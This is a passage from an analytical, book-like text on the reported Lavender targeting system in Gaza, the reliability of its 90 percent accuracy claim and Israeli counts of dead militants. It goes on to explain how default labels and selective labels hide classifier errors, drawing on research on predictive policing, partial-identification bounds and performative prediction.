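In the US campaigns, analysts did most of the sorting by watching video and listening to calls. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly left much of it to a machine-learning system called Lavender. The war there began after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, in which about 1,200 people died. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language sister site Local Call, revealed the system the following April.

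Its author, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. All spoke anonymously. The magazine shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's parallel report does not independently confirm them.

### How the system reportedly worked

Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The model looks for those members' characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It scores almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant.

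A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's military AI, also described a scoring system. Its sources said a person's score could rise for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phone numbers and addresses, or appearing in Hamas files.

Somebody has to set a threshold to turn scores into a list of targets. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and that "people of flesh and blood" made the decisions. The list reached 37,000 people at its peak, according to a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B.

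Most of the 37,000 were supposedly junior. In earlier wars Israel had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long investigation of each one. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing. Intelligence staff could not investigate tens of thousands of people by hand, and according to B., they did not know who the junior members were because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

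The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this account. They told the magazine that their systems are "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify each target. Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman quoted by UPI (2024), described Lavender as a database to aid analysts and "not a list of operatives eligible for attack". He said that an intelligence officer and a field commander had to approve each target. A statement by the IDF (2024) classes the tools as "big data processing", a technique it says militaries use worldwide.

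UPI found Shoshani's distinction unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. Still, the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the spokesmen described what IDF directives require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war.

### The sample behind the figure

Intelligence staff at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, they manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had identified 90 percent of them correctly. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone.

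In one respect this was a better test than the one the NSA ran on its courier-finding model. The Israeli staff checked people whom the system had picked out of the real population, so their result was an estimate of precision. The sample was also large enough. If it contained 300 people, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

Sampling error alone would then put the true accuracy between about 87 and 93 percent. On a list of 37,000 people, about 2,400 to 5,000 would not belong there.

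A larger doubt concerns the evidence the checkers used to decide who was a militant, which the magazine does not report. The check came before or around the start of the main ground invasion, so they probably relied on intercepted calls, phone records and files, much like the data Lavender had processed. Calls that led the model to wrongly classify a man as a fighter could easily have misled an analyst too.

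Suppose that 240 people in a sample of 300 were fighters. Analysts who confirmed all 240, but also wrongly confirmed half of the other 60, would report 270 correct out of 300, or 90 percent, although the true precision was 80 percent. Analysts could also understate the precision by refusing to confirm real fighters about whom they had little information. Checking more people would not fix either problem, because it would only give a more exact estimate of how often the analysts agreed with the model.

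The 90 percent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The magazine reports that they tested a person's "affiliation with Hamas", an organisation that also ran Gaza's government, police and civil defence. Elsewhere it treats the remaining 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing, which implies a narrower test. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the system partly on data about Internal Security Ministry employees and civil defence workers. If the checkers were equally loose, they would have counted a police officer as a correct identification.

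The threshold also changed. On days with too few targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the military used a broader definition of an operative, and the system then listed police officers and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, so precision should fall. For example, if the sample came from a list of 20,000 people with 90 percent precision, and a lower threshold added 17,000 people, 60 percent of them fighters, the precision of the whole list would drop to 76 percent. The threshold that applied when staff drew the sample is not public.

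The war probably made the data harder to interpret. Before the war, frequent changes of phone and address may have been a useful sign that someone was in hiding. Bombing and evacuation orders then displaced almost the entire population, and people lost their phones or gave them to relatives, so ordinary families began behaving in ways that had raised a person's score. Engineers may have adjusted the model for this, but no officer in either investigation mentions it. In an interview summarised by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a project at Utrecht University, the researcher Marijn Hoijtink objected that the military had reportedly tested the system only once, early in the campaign, and that nobody could verify the result.

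The officers disagree about how long the military relied on the figure. One said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks into the war, the military added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems. If the first officer is right, many of these strikes took place before the sample check. None said how many of the 37,000 the military attacked, though B. spoke of "thousands".

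### Twenty seconds per target

B. said that once officers trusted the system, they checked only that the target was a man. He listened for a male or female voice, spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day. The reasoning was that the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

This check could catch women whom the system had listed by mistake, but it let through every wrongly listed man. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". The military would then bomb that person at home with his family. The Lieber Institute calls indicators such as communication patterns, names and devices once associated with militants "far from definitive". The sample check may not have detected errors caused by a phone changing hands, because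 analysts could have been right that a named man belonged to Hamas without knowing who would be carrying his phone on the night of the strike.

The voice check could have produced a rough estimate of how often a phone was with the wrong person. Suppose officers heard a woman's voice in five cases out of 100, and phones that had changed hands were as likely to be with men as with women. Then in about five more cases the phone would be with the wrong man, and the officers would have approved the strike. None of the officers mentions anyone keeping a tally of the cases where they heard a woman.

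The Washington Post describes more varied human checks. Its sources said that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, although that range also covers the Gospel, a companion system that proposes buildings and other structures. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but the military reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

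These accounts partly support both sides. They confirm that the procedure required human work beyond the score, as the IDF maintains, but also that staff sometimes skipped that work. They aren't fully independent of the earlier investigation, because both outlets relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people.

Some of the officers defended the method. B. said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" far more than he would trust a soldier whose friend had been killed two days earlier. His argument is serious, because analysts working without Lavender also make mistakes, and grief or anger could lead them to make more. But testing it would require those analysts' error rate on similar people, which neither investigation includes. The IDF told the Post that, if anything, its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI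 in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy.

### No damage assessment for junior targets

In previous wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. One method was to listen to the phone calls of bereaved relatives. In the last part of the +972 investigation, which Green Social Thought reprinted, officers say the military dropped these checks for junior targets marked by AI to save time. The air force reported whether the building had blown up, and the staff moved on to the next target. "You don't know exactly how many you killed, and who you killed," one officer said. The military still made these checks for senior commanders.

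US investigators in Iraq and Syria could at least argue that bomb sites were too dangerous to visit. The Israeli military could listen to relatives' calls without sending anyone to the site, but it had apparently decided that junior targets were not worth the staff time.

Even the full procedure would not have tested Lavender completely, because confirming that a listed man was dead doesn't show that he was a fighter. But his relatives might have said on the phone that he was a policeman, or that he had been using his brother's phone. A regular sample of such calls would have given the military a second estimate of Lavender's accuracy to compare with the 90 percent figure.

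Some mistakes came to light anyway. Three officers described a strike on a family home where the target turned out not to have been inside. Another recalled a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved with his family to another house by the time the bomb fell at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building it hit.

These errors compound. Suppose 90 percent of the people on the list were fighters, 90 percent of the phones were still with their owners, and 80 percent of targets were still at home when the bomb fell. If these probabilities were independent, only about 65 percent of strikes would kill the fighter they were aimed at. The sample check covered at most the first of these probabilities.

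Staff who did discover a mistake might not have been able to trace it to Lavender. Former officials told The Washington Post that senior commanders received intelligence reports that did not distinguish between an algorithm's prediction and information from a human source. One said he was not sure the person writing the report knew the difference.

### Civilians killed beside a target

A more accurate list would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths that the officers described, because the military attacked the men on it at home, usually at night. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the military permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF replied that it examines each target individually and does not attack when it expects excessive civilian harm.

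One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten other people. The table applies his example to 100 strikes that kill everyone inside, and assumes that the listed man is always at home.

| | List 90% correct | List 100% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters killed | 90 | 100 |
| Men mistaken for fighters | 10 | 0 |
| Other people in the houses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fighters as a share of the dead | 8.2% | 9.1% |

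If the military still carried out 100 strikes, a perfect list would reduce civilian deaths by only 1 percent, from 1,010 to 1,000. But the false positives matter more than that figure suggests, because the ten mistaken strikes killed 110 people in houses with no fighter inside, so there was no military gain to weigh against their deaths.

It also means that nobody can infer Lavender's precision from the civilian share of the dead, because that share could be very high even if nearly everyone on the list was a fighter.

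The military's advance estimates of how many people would be in a house were also flawed. According to the officers, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. A soldier told the Post about a similar formula based on the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

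A neighbourhood average is likely to be too low for the houses that the military bombed. Suppose ten houses have ten residents each, and five of the families flee. The software assigns five people to every house, although five are empty and five still hold ten. The military attacked after its tracking system had placed a target at home, so it would usually bomb an occupied house. Families who had fled often sheltered with others, which would raise the number of people in those houses further. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. Without damage assessments, the military could not compare its estimates with the number of dead.

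### Israel's totals of dead militants

Israeli officials regularly announced how many militants the military had killed. In August 2025, +972 Magazine published *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian that compared these announcements with an internal intelligence database.

| Date | Militants killed | Origin of the figure |
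|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | over 10,000 | senior security official, by implication |
| December 2023 | 7,860 | military assessment for the government |
| February 2024 | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later | military |
| August 2024 | 17,000 | military |
| October 2024 | 14,000 "with high probability" | military |
| November 2024 | close to 20,000 | Prime Minister Netanyahu |
| January 2025 | 20,000 | outgoing chief of staff |
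| May 2025 | about 8,900 | internal database |
| June 2025 | 23,000 | Israeli think tank citing military sources |

A running total of deaths can fall only if someone revises it or changes the counting method. A security source told the magazine that the method had changed. Early in the war, the military relied on reports from field commanders, such as "I killed five terrorists". An intelligence source said that some of the later claims came from the army's Southern Command, which had estimated about 17,000 dead militants without a list of names.

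The internal database lists by name 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the two armed wings, reportedly based on the groups' own captured documents. By May 2025 it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, and it linked each certain death to a specific piece of intelligence. The reporters obtained the totals but not the names or the evidence, and could not verify the captured documents.

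This record is much better than a commander's estimate because someone can look up and correct individual entries. Its total is also closer to the figure that Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials gave the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada in December 2024. They told him that Israel had killed about 6,500 of their members, although they had their own reasons to understate losses.

The 83 percent in the headline comes from subtracting the 8,900 from the 53,000 deaths the Gaza Health Ministry had counted at the time, and treating everyone else as a civilian. But some of the others were probably fighters. The magazine's sources said the database leaves out members whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. If 5,000 of these others had been fighters, the civilian share would be 74 percent. With the chief of staff's figure of 20,000 militants, it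 would be 62 percent.

The magazine argues that the civilian share could also be higher than 83 percent, because the ministry's total probably missed many deaths. Those deaths would raise the share only if they were overwhelmingly civilian, so "at least 83 percent" is too strong. The database still undermines the official claim of roughly one civilian killed for every militant. To defend that claim for May 2025, the military would have to show that about 17,600 of the dead it had not identified by name were militants.

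The IDF confirmed that the database exists. Its first reply to the reporters did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the IDF called the figures incorrect and said its assessments relied on damage assessment methods and cross-checking. It did not explain how this applied to targets for which, according to the officers, staff had stopped doing damage assessments.

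The military could also use the list of names to test Lavender, by checking how many of the people the system marked appear in the captured documents. The documents may be incomplete or out of date, and they may not be fully independent of Lavender's scores, since being named in Hamas files could raise a person's score. They would still be a better standard than a second look at the same phone data. Neither +972 Magazine nor the Post reports such a comparison.

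### People killed in closed zones

Ground troops also recorded dead people as militants because of where they had died. In December 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published accounts from soldiers and officers who had served in the Netzarim Corridor, a militarised strip about seven kilometres wide that cuts across Gaza. *Israel media report accuses troops of indiscriminate killing of Gaza civilians*, an AFP report, quotes a soldier recalling his battalion commander's rule: "Anyone crossing the line is a terrorist -- no exceptions, no civilians."

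Under this rule, crossing the line was enough to make someone a target and to determine how they were classified after death. Common Dreams' *Israeli Troops Recount Indiscriminate Murder of Civilians in Gaza 'Kill Zone'* quotes a veteran who said that troops were killing civilians "who are then counted as terrorists", and that units competed over the numbers.

An officer told Haaretz about an announcement that troops had killed 200 militants, when only ten of the dead "were confirmed as known Hamas operatives". Middle East Eye quotes him as adding that "no one questioned the public announcement". The other 190 may have included fighters unknown to intelligence, so on these figures alone, anywhere from 5 to 100 percent of the dead could have been militants. But somebody had evidently checked identities, since the officer knew about the ten, and the announced figure apparently stayed at 200.

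+972 Magazine describes a similar case in Rafah, in southern Gaza. A battalion killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, but one of its officers said all except two had been unarmed. This isn't conclusive either, since a member of an armed group can be unarmed, but it removes the most obvious reason for calling them fighters.

Commanders had an incentive not to check whether the people they killed were militants. Early in the war, the head of Unit 8200 circulated a daily graph of militants killed, and one source said officers watched the numbers go up as if it were a football game. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former ombudsman for soldiers' complaints, said that the military had made killing its measure of success and that commanders lied about their totals as a result. He also said that soldiers who examined the bodies had told him most were civilians. His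 account is second-hand, but it suggests that the military sometimes had access to the evidence it needed to correct its count.

The military denied the Haaretz allegations and told AFP that all its activities in the corridor followed structured procedures and orders approved at the highest level (*Israel army pushes back against media report on Gaza civilian killings*).

### The death toll in 2026

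In January 2026 Israeli media reported that the military had accepted a toll of around 70,000 Palestinian dead, after years of casting doubt on the Health Ministry's figures (Reuters, 2026). Shoshani replied that the reports "do not reflect official data" (The New Arab, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*). The ministry's count was then 71,667, and by June it had passed 73,000 (AP, *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000*, 2026).

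Agreement on the total would not settle how many of the dead were fighters. A senior military official said in the January briefing that the IDF was still working out how many were combatants and how many were civilians, according to The American Israelite's *IDF official says 71,000 killed in Gaza war*. All Israel News' *Gaza death toll* nevertheless gives an Israeli estimate of around 25,000 dead Hamas militants.

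That estimate is hard to reconcile with the database. Between May 2025 and January 2026 the ministry's total rose by about 18,700, while the number of dead militants would have had to rise by 16,100, from 8,900 to 25,000. If both militant counts used the same method, and all the additional militants had died in those months, they would make up 86 percent of the new deaths. Intelligence staff may have identified some militants who had died earlier, but most of the difference probably consists of people the military counts as militants without having matched them to a name on its list.

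## How default labels hide a classifier's errors

In most of the campaigns described so far, officials reportedly counted unidentified men as fighters. The effect on the recorded error rate is easiest to see in an invented campaign, where we can set the true numbers.

Suppose a force kills 1,000 people. Of these, 750 are fighters, 200 are civilian men whom its targeting classifier mistook for fighters, and 50 are women and children who died beside them. Officials always recognise the women and children as civilians. They record every man as an enemy unless evidence clears him, and they clear 5 percent of the civilian men, or 10 people. The record then lists 60 civilians, which is 6 percent of the dead, although the true share is 25 percent.

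Now suppose the classifier gets worse, perhaps because fighters have changed their habits or commanders have lowered the threshold for a strike. The next 1,000 dead include 550 fighters and 400 civilian men.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters killed | 750 | 550 |
| Civilian men killed | 200 | 400 |
| Women and children killed | 50 | 50 |
| Civilian men cleared after death | 10 | 20 |
| Civilian share in the record | 6% | 7% |
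| True civilian share | 25% | 45% |
| Precision calculated from the record | 99% | 98% |
| True precision | 79% | 58% |

The force is killing twice as many innocent men, and the recorded civilian share has risen by one percentage point. A commander would probably put that down to chance. By the usual 95 percent standard, a rise from 6 to 7 percent would stand out from random variation only after nearly 5,000 deaths in each period. With accurate records, the rise from 25 to 45 percent would meet the same standard after about 40. (Both numbers assume that each death is independent. Strikes kill people in groups, so the real requirements would be higher.)

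The record is also misleading about the kind of mistake the force is making. In the first period, four-fifths of the civilians killed are men whom the classifier mistook for combatants. But 50 of the 60 recorded civilians are women and children, so the main problem appears to be harm to bystanders.

### The general formula

Five quantities describe the example, each a fraction between 0 and 1:

- k is the share of the dead who are women and children
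- m is the share of the dead who are civilian men
- c is the chance that officials clear a civilian man after his death
- t is the true civilian share
- r is the recorded civilian share

The true and recorded shares are then:

t = k + m

r = k + c × m

For the first period, r is 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.06. If m changes while k and c stay the same, then:

change in r = c × change in m

An increase in wrongly targeted men therefore raises the recorded rate only in proportion to their chance of being cleared, c. When c is 5 percent, a rise of 20 percentage points in m adds one point to the recorded rate. The same rise would add all 20 points if officials cleared every civilian man, and nothing if they cleared none.

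Somebody who has only the record can calculate r − k, which equals c × m. In the first period this product is 1 percent, but many combinations of c and m have the same product:

| Chance of being cleared (c) | Civilian men among the dead (m) | True civilian share (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 6% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 2% | 50% | 55% |
| 1.05% | 95% | 100% |

All five campaigns would produce the same record, with 6 percent civilians. In the last one the force has not killed a single fighter.

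Trends in the recorded civilian share are just as ambiguous. A rise from 6 to 7 percent could mean that the number of wrongly targeted men had doubled, or that targeting was unchanged and officials had begun clearing 10 percent of the civilian men killed instead of 5. A force that hires more investigators may therefore appear to be getting worse at targeting, and one that cuts investigators may appear to be improving while its targeting gets worse. If civilian men double to 40 percent of those killed while the proportion of them cleared falls from 5 to 2 percent, the recorded civilian share drops to 5.8 percent, although the true share has risen to 45.

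In official US figures for strikes outside the main war zones, the share of non-combatants among those killed fell from at least 2.4 percent in 2009–2015 to 0.2 percent in 2016. Better targeting could explain the drop, but so could a lower chance of recognising that a dead person was a civilian.

Where being near a fighter is good evidence that someone is a fighter, the default label will usually be right. In the example, 80 percent of the people recorded as enemies in the first period really are fighters. In the second period only 59 percent are, but the record barely changes, so even a default that is mostly right at first can become less accurate without anyone being able to tell from the record.

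### Missing labels and default labels

If officials had left the status of unidentified men blank, the record would have been less complete but more informative. The notation in Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, makes the difference precise. They study algorithms for decisions such as bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would misbehave before trial only if it releases him. They write the available data as:

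Y = Z × Y*

Y* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if somebody observed that outcome and 0 if nobody did, and Y is the product of the two. For strikes, let Y* be 1 for a civilian and 0 for a fighter. Y is then 0 both for a confirmed fighter and for a man nobody identified. An analyst who also has Z can tell these two cases apart, but the reported counting rule amounts to keeping Y and discarding Z.

Even when Z is kept, accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes can be too high, as Liu and colleagues warn. This can happen, for instance, if the people a court refused to release would not have reoffended. But the court at least knows how many people it detained, and so how many outcomes are missing.

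Lenders have a similar problem, because they see repayments only from the applicants they approve. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two common responses. Some lenders build and test their models on approved applicants alone, which can be highly misleading when they use the models on all applicants. Others use "reject inference", estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, for example by extrapolating from approved ones.

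A counting rule also fills in missing outcomes, but much more crudely, because officials give every unidentified man the same value regardless of the evidence about similar men. If they don't mark these entries as guesses, nobody can remove them later.

Suppose that the officials in the invented campaign had used three categories, and that investigators could positively confirm 40 percent of the fighters:

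| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fighters | 300 | 220 |
| Confirmed civilians | 60 | 70 |
| Unknown | 640 | 710 |

This record doesn't reveal the true civilian share either, but it would be hard to mistake for evidence that 94 percent of the dead were fighters. It also shows that the number of confirmed fighters fell by more than a quarter, which might lead someone to ask why.

### Worst-case bounds

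An analyst can still draw a limited conclusion from a record with unknowns. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains a method that he first proposed in 1989, which makes no assumptions about the missing cases. It begins by splitting the dead into those whom investigators identified and those whom they did not:

true civilian share = (civilian share of the identified × fraction identified) + (civilian share of the unidentified × fraction unidentified)

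The record contains everything on the right-hand side except the civilian share of the unidentified, which is between 0 and 1. Setting that share to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible answers, which are 6 and 70 percent for the first period of the example and 7 and 78 percent for the second. The width of the range always equals the fraction of the dead whom nobody identified, which is 64 percent in the first period and 71 percent in the second.

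The counting rule produces the 6 percent at the bottom of the first range. Officials who apply the rule present the most favourable value that the evidence allows as a measurement. The legal rule for cases of doubt gives the top of the range, 70 percent.

Many researchers would choose a value in between by assuming that the data are "missing at random", which here means that the unidentified dead include the same share of civilians as the identified. That gives 17 percent for the first period and 24 percent for the second. Both estimates are closer to the truth than the recorded figures but still too low, because investigators in the example confirm fighters more easily than they clear civilian men. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside a well-run randomised experiment.

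Recording more strikes in the same way would not narrow the range. If the force killed ten times as many people and identified the same proportions of them, the range would still run from 6 to 70 percent. Only better data can reduce this kind of uncertainty, which Manski distinguishes from sampling error, the kind that shrinks as a sample grows.

Even a wide range is useful for strike records, because a commander can see from its width how many of the dead nobody has identified. Three statisticians, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, suggested a similar worst-case treatment of unanswered survey questions in 1954, but Cochran later backed away from it because the possible errors were too large to be helpful. Manski replies that if the range is wide, researchers should admit that they know little. They can then add assumptions one by one and show how much each narrows the range, though stronger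 assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

Bounds can also be calculated when some labels are wrong instead of missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes work by Horowitz and Manski on "corrupted" data, where the chance of an error may depend on the truth. Default labels fit this description, because only civilians can be mislabeled in the invented campaign. An analyst who knew that at most 20 percent of the labels were wrong could place the first period's civilian share between 6 and 26 percent, but the 20 percent limit would have to come from outside the record. Other economists have tightened such bounds by verifying part of the data, in studies of school performance where some test scores may be invalid.

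### What would narrow the range for Haymaker

In the busiest five months of Operation Haymaker, the military labelled all 155 people killed by its airstrikes as enemies killed in action (EKIA). If those 155 include the 19 jackpots, and the jackpots are the only confirmed fighters, then the status of the other 136 is unknown. The share of non-fighters among the dead could be anywhere from 0 to 88 percent. Labelling them all EKIA assumes it is 0.

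Neither end of the range seems likely, but narrowing it would take evidence about the people killed, such as names, seized papers, intercepted calls made after the strike, or testimony from relatives and neighbours.

Each person investigators identified would narrow the range by about 0.6 percentage points. What they could infer about the remaining deaths would depend heavily on how they chose which ones to investigate. Suppose they established the status of 40 of the 136 and found that ten were not fighters. The worst-case range would be 6 to 68 percent if they had picked the 40 easiest cases. With a random sample of 40, they could estimate with 95 percent confidence that non-fighters made up roughly 12 to 32 percent of the dead.

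Evidence about other people can also help, but only with an added assumption. In Manski's example, three doctors' records put their patients' chance of survival at 40 to 70 percent, 20 to 60 percent and 50 to 100 percent. If the chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 percent.

For Haymaker, the comparison group could be the 48 prisoners from the raids who were not targets. If interrogators had concluded that 30 were fighters and ten were not, and could not decide about the other eight, between 21 and 38 percent of the prisoners would be non-fighters. If the people who died beside targets in airstrikes resembled those captured beside them, between 18 and 33 percent of all 155 dead, including the targets, would be non-fighters. That assumption is disputable, but it is stated openly, so critics can challenge it.

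### Retraining a model on its own guesses

Wrong labels can also affect later strikes if someone uses them to update the classifier. This danger is hypothetical for computer models, because no public evidence discussed here, including the published accounts of SKYNET and Lavender, shows that anyone retrained a targeting model on strike records. Human analysts can also learn informally from wrong labels. If they hear that a strike on three men loading a truck killed three militants, they have a reason to trust the same signs next time.

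Retraining adjusts a model to fit new examples. Let p be the true precision of some pattern, such as frequent changes of phone. With c as the chance that officials clear a civilian man, the precision in the record is:

recorded precision = 1 − c × (1 − p)

When c is 5 percent, a pattern that is always wrong still has a recorded precision of 95 percent, compared with 100 percent for one that is always right. Training on such a record would mostly confirm the model's earlier guesses, because the decision to strike leads to the label "enemy" in nearly every case.

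The chance of being cleared also differs from place to place, and this could make a bad pattern look better than a good one. Suppose one pattern is right 90 percent of the time in a city where relatives and reporters get 30 percent of dead civilian men cleared, so its recorded precision is 97 percent. Another pattern is right only 30 percent of the time, but it is used in remote valleys where officials clear just 2 percent of dead civilian men, so its recorded precision is 98.6 percent. A model trained on both records would rank the second pattern higher, and strikes would shift towards places where mistakes are rarely discovered.

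### What the policing studies found

*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, examines a similar loop in predictive policing, where software directs police patrols using past crime records. To measure drug use in Oakland, California, without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests, however, were about 200 times more frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

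They then ran the arrest data through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold such software. For each day of 2011, the algorithm flagged areas for extra patrols, mostly places where police were already making many arrests. This policing would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal.

In another simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would discover 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and other areas widened. They wrote that the algorithm was "predicting future policing, not future crime". Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which being sent to an area leads police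 to believe it has the most crime.

According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This limits what the study shows about PredPol's product, but the company's reason concedes the main point, that records of selective enforcement are poor training data. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not study predictions that PredPol had actually made. Few outsiders had studied such predictions, because the companies did not publish their raw data.

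Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics of the loop. In their simplest model, one officer patrols one of two areas each day. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. The chance that the next new ball is for area A is:

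(nA × λA) ÷ (nA × λA + nB × λB)

Here nA and nB are the numbers of balls for each area, and λA and λB are the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. An accurate comparison of the areas would use only the two λs. The ball counts also affect the result because the officer can discover crimes only where she goes. If the areas have equal crime but the urn contains 90 red balls and 10 black ones, 90 percent of the new balls will be red.

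Ensign and colleagues proved that a small difference in crime rates between two areas can eventually send nearly all patrols to one of them. If a visit reveals a crime 10 percent of the time in area A and 11 percent of the time in area B, an accurate system would send about 52 percent of patrols to B, but in their model B's share approaches 100 percent. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the model's starting conditions, so the split doesn't show that the rates are equal.

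Police learn of crimes that residents report even when no officer is nearby. Including these reports reduced the model's error but did not remove it. In a simulation with Oakland data, the busiest area should have received 57 percent of the patrols divided between it and the second busiest, but it received all of them when the model used only crimes that officers had discovered. Reports from relatives and journalists could similarly correct some errors in strike records, if officials accepted them.

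The policing model has better feedback than the strike record in one respect, because a patrol that finds no crime adds no ball. Under the reported counting rule, almost every man killed adds an "enemy" to the record. Suppose that each ball stands for a strike on a man in one of two areas, and that officials never clear anyone. Every draw then adds a ball, so the result is the same as for two areas with equal rates. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, even if 80 percent of the men struck in one area are fighters and only 10 percent in the other.

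Ensign and colleagues can repair their model by giving less weight to discoveries in areas that police already visit often. This adjusts for where officers looked but can't correct false entries. They acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime does not follow the true crime rate.

### When every selected case looks like a success

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study models that are repeatedly retrained while their decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. "Performative" means that using a model can change the population it predicts, as when applicants alter their behaviour to get a loan. Their toy example shows that retraining can go wrong even when the population doesn't change.

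In terms of loans, there are two types of applicant, and everybody would repay. Type −1 makes up 90 percent of applicants and type +1 makes up 10 percent. The model has a single adjustable number, θ (theta), which can be anything from zero to a maximum B. It multiplies θ by the applicant's type to get a score, and converts the score into a predicted chance of repayment:

predicted chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ × type))

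The lender approves anyone with a score of zero or more. If it could see how all applicants would behave, the best available value of θ would be zero, because any positive value lowers the prediction for the 90 percent of applicants who are type −1.

But suppose the lender starts with a small positive θ. It rejects every type −1 applicant and lends only to type +1, who all repay. When it retrains on those results, a larger θ always fits better, so θ jumps to B, as far from the right answer as the model allows. If B were 3, the model would give type −1 applicants a 5 percent chance of repaying, when all of them would.

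In this example, labels are missing for the people the lender rejects but correct for the people it approves. In strike records, even the labels for the people selected may be wrong. If officials record every man killed as an enemy fighter, the data for retraining the model include only men it selected, all with that label. These are the same data as in the toy example, and they would push the model to the same extreme even if none of the men had been fighters.

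Valdrighi and colleagues used worst-case bounds for rejected applicants in simulated lending and got much closer to the results of a lender with complete information. Their method relies on correct labels for approved applicants, so it would not work on labels assigned by default without some independent check.

### Fighters whom nobody flags

Strike records contain even less information about false negatives, the fighters a classifier misses. Some turn up later as prisoners, in captured documents or in an attack, but only irregularly, and a force would then have to check whether its classifier had ever assessed them.

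Default labels can hide these errors too. When the NSA tested its courier model, it counted all 100,000 random phone users as innocent, so flagging a real courier among them would have counted as a mistake. If there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million phones, the sample would have contained about two, so the effect on that test was probably small. The effect would be larger in a population with many unknown fighters. A model trained with those fighters labeled as civilians would learn to classify similar people as civilians.

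## What bail, medicine and child welfare teach about unseen outcomes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge has to predict whether the defendant would commit a crime or miss a court date if released. The court eventually finds out only for defendants who are released, so a judge who jails a harmless defendant gets no sign of the mistake.

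Hospitals and child-welfare agencies have the same problem. Their data have selective labels, meaning that the decision being studied determines whose outcomes become known. Researchers in these fields have developed several ways to correct for the missing outcomes, but each relies on an assumption that may not hold for air strikes.

### Learning from lenient judges

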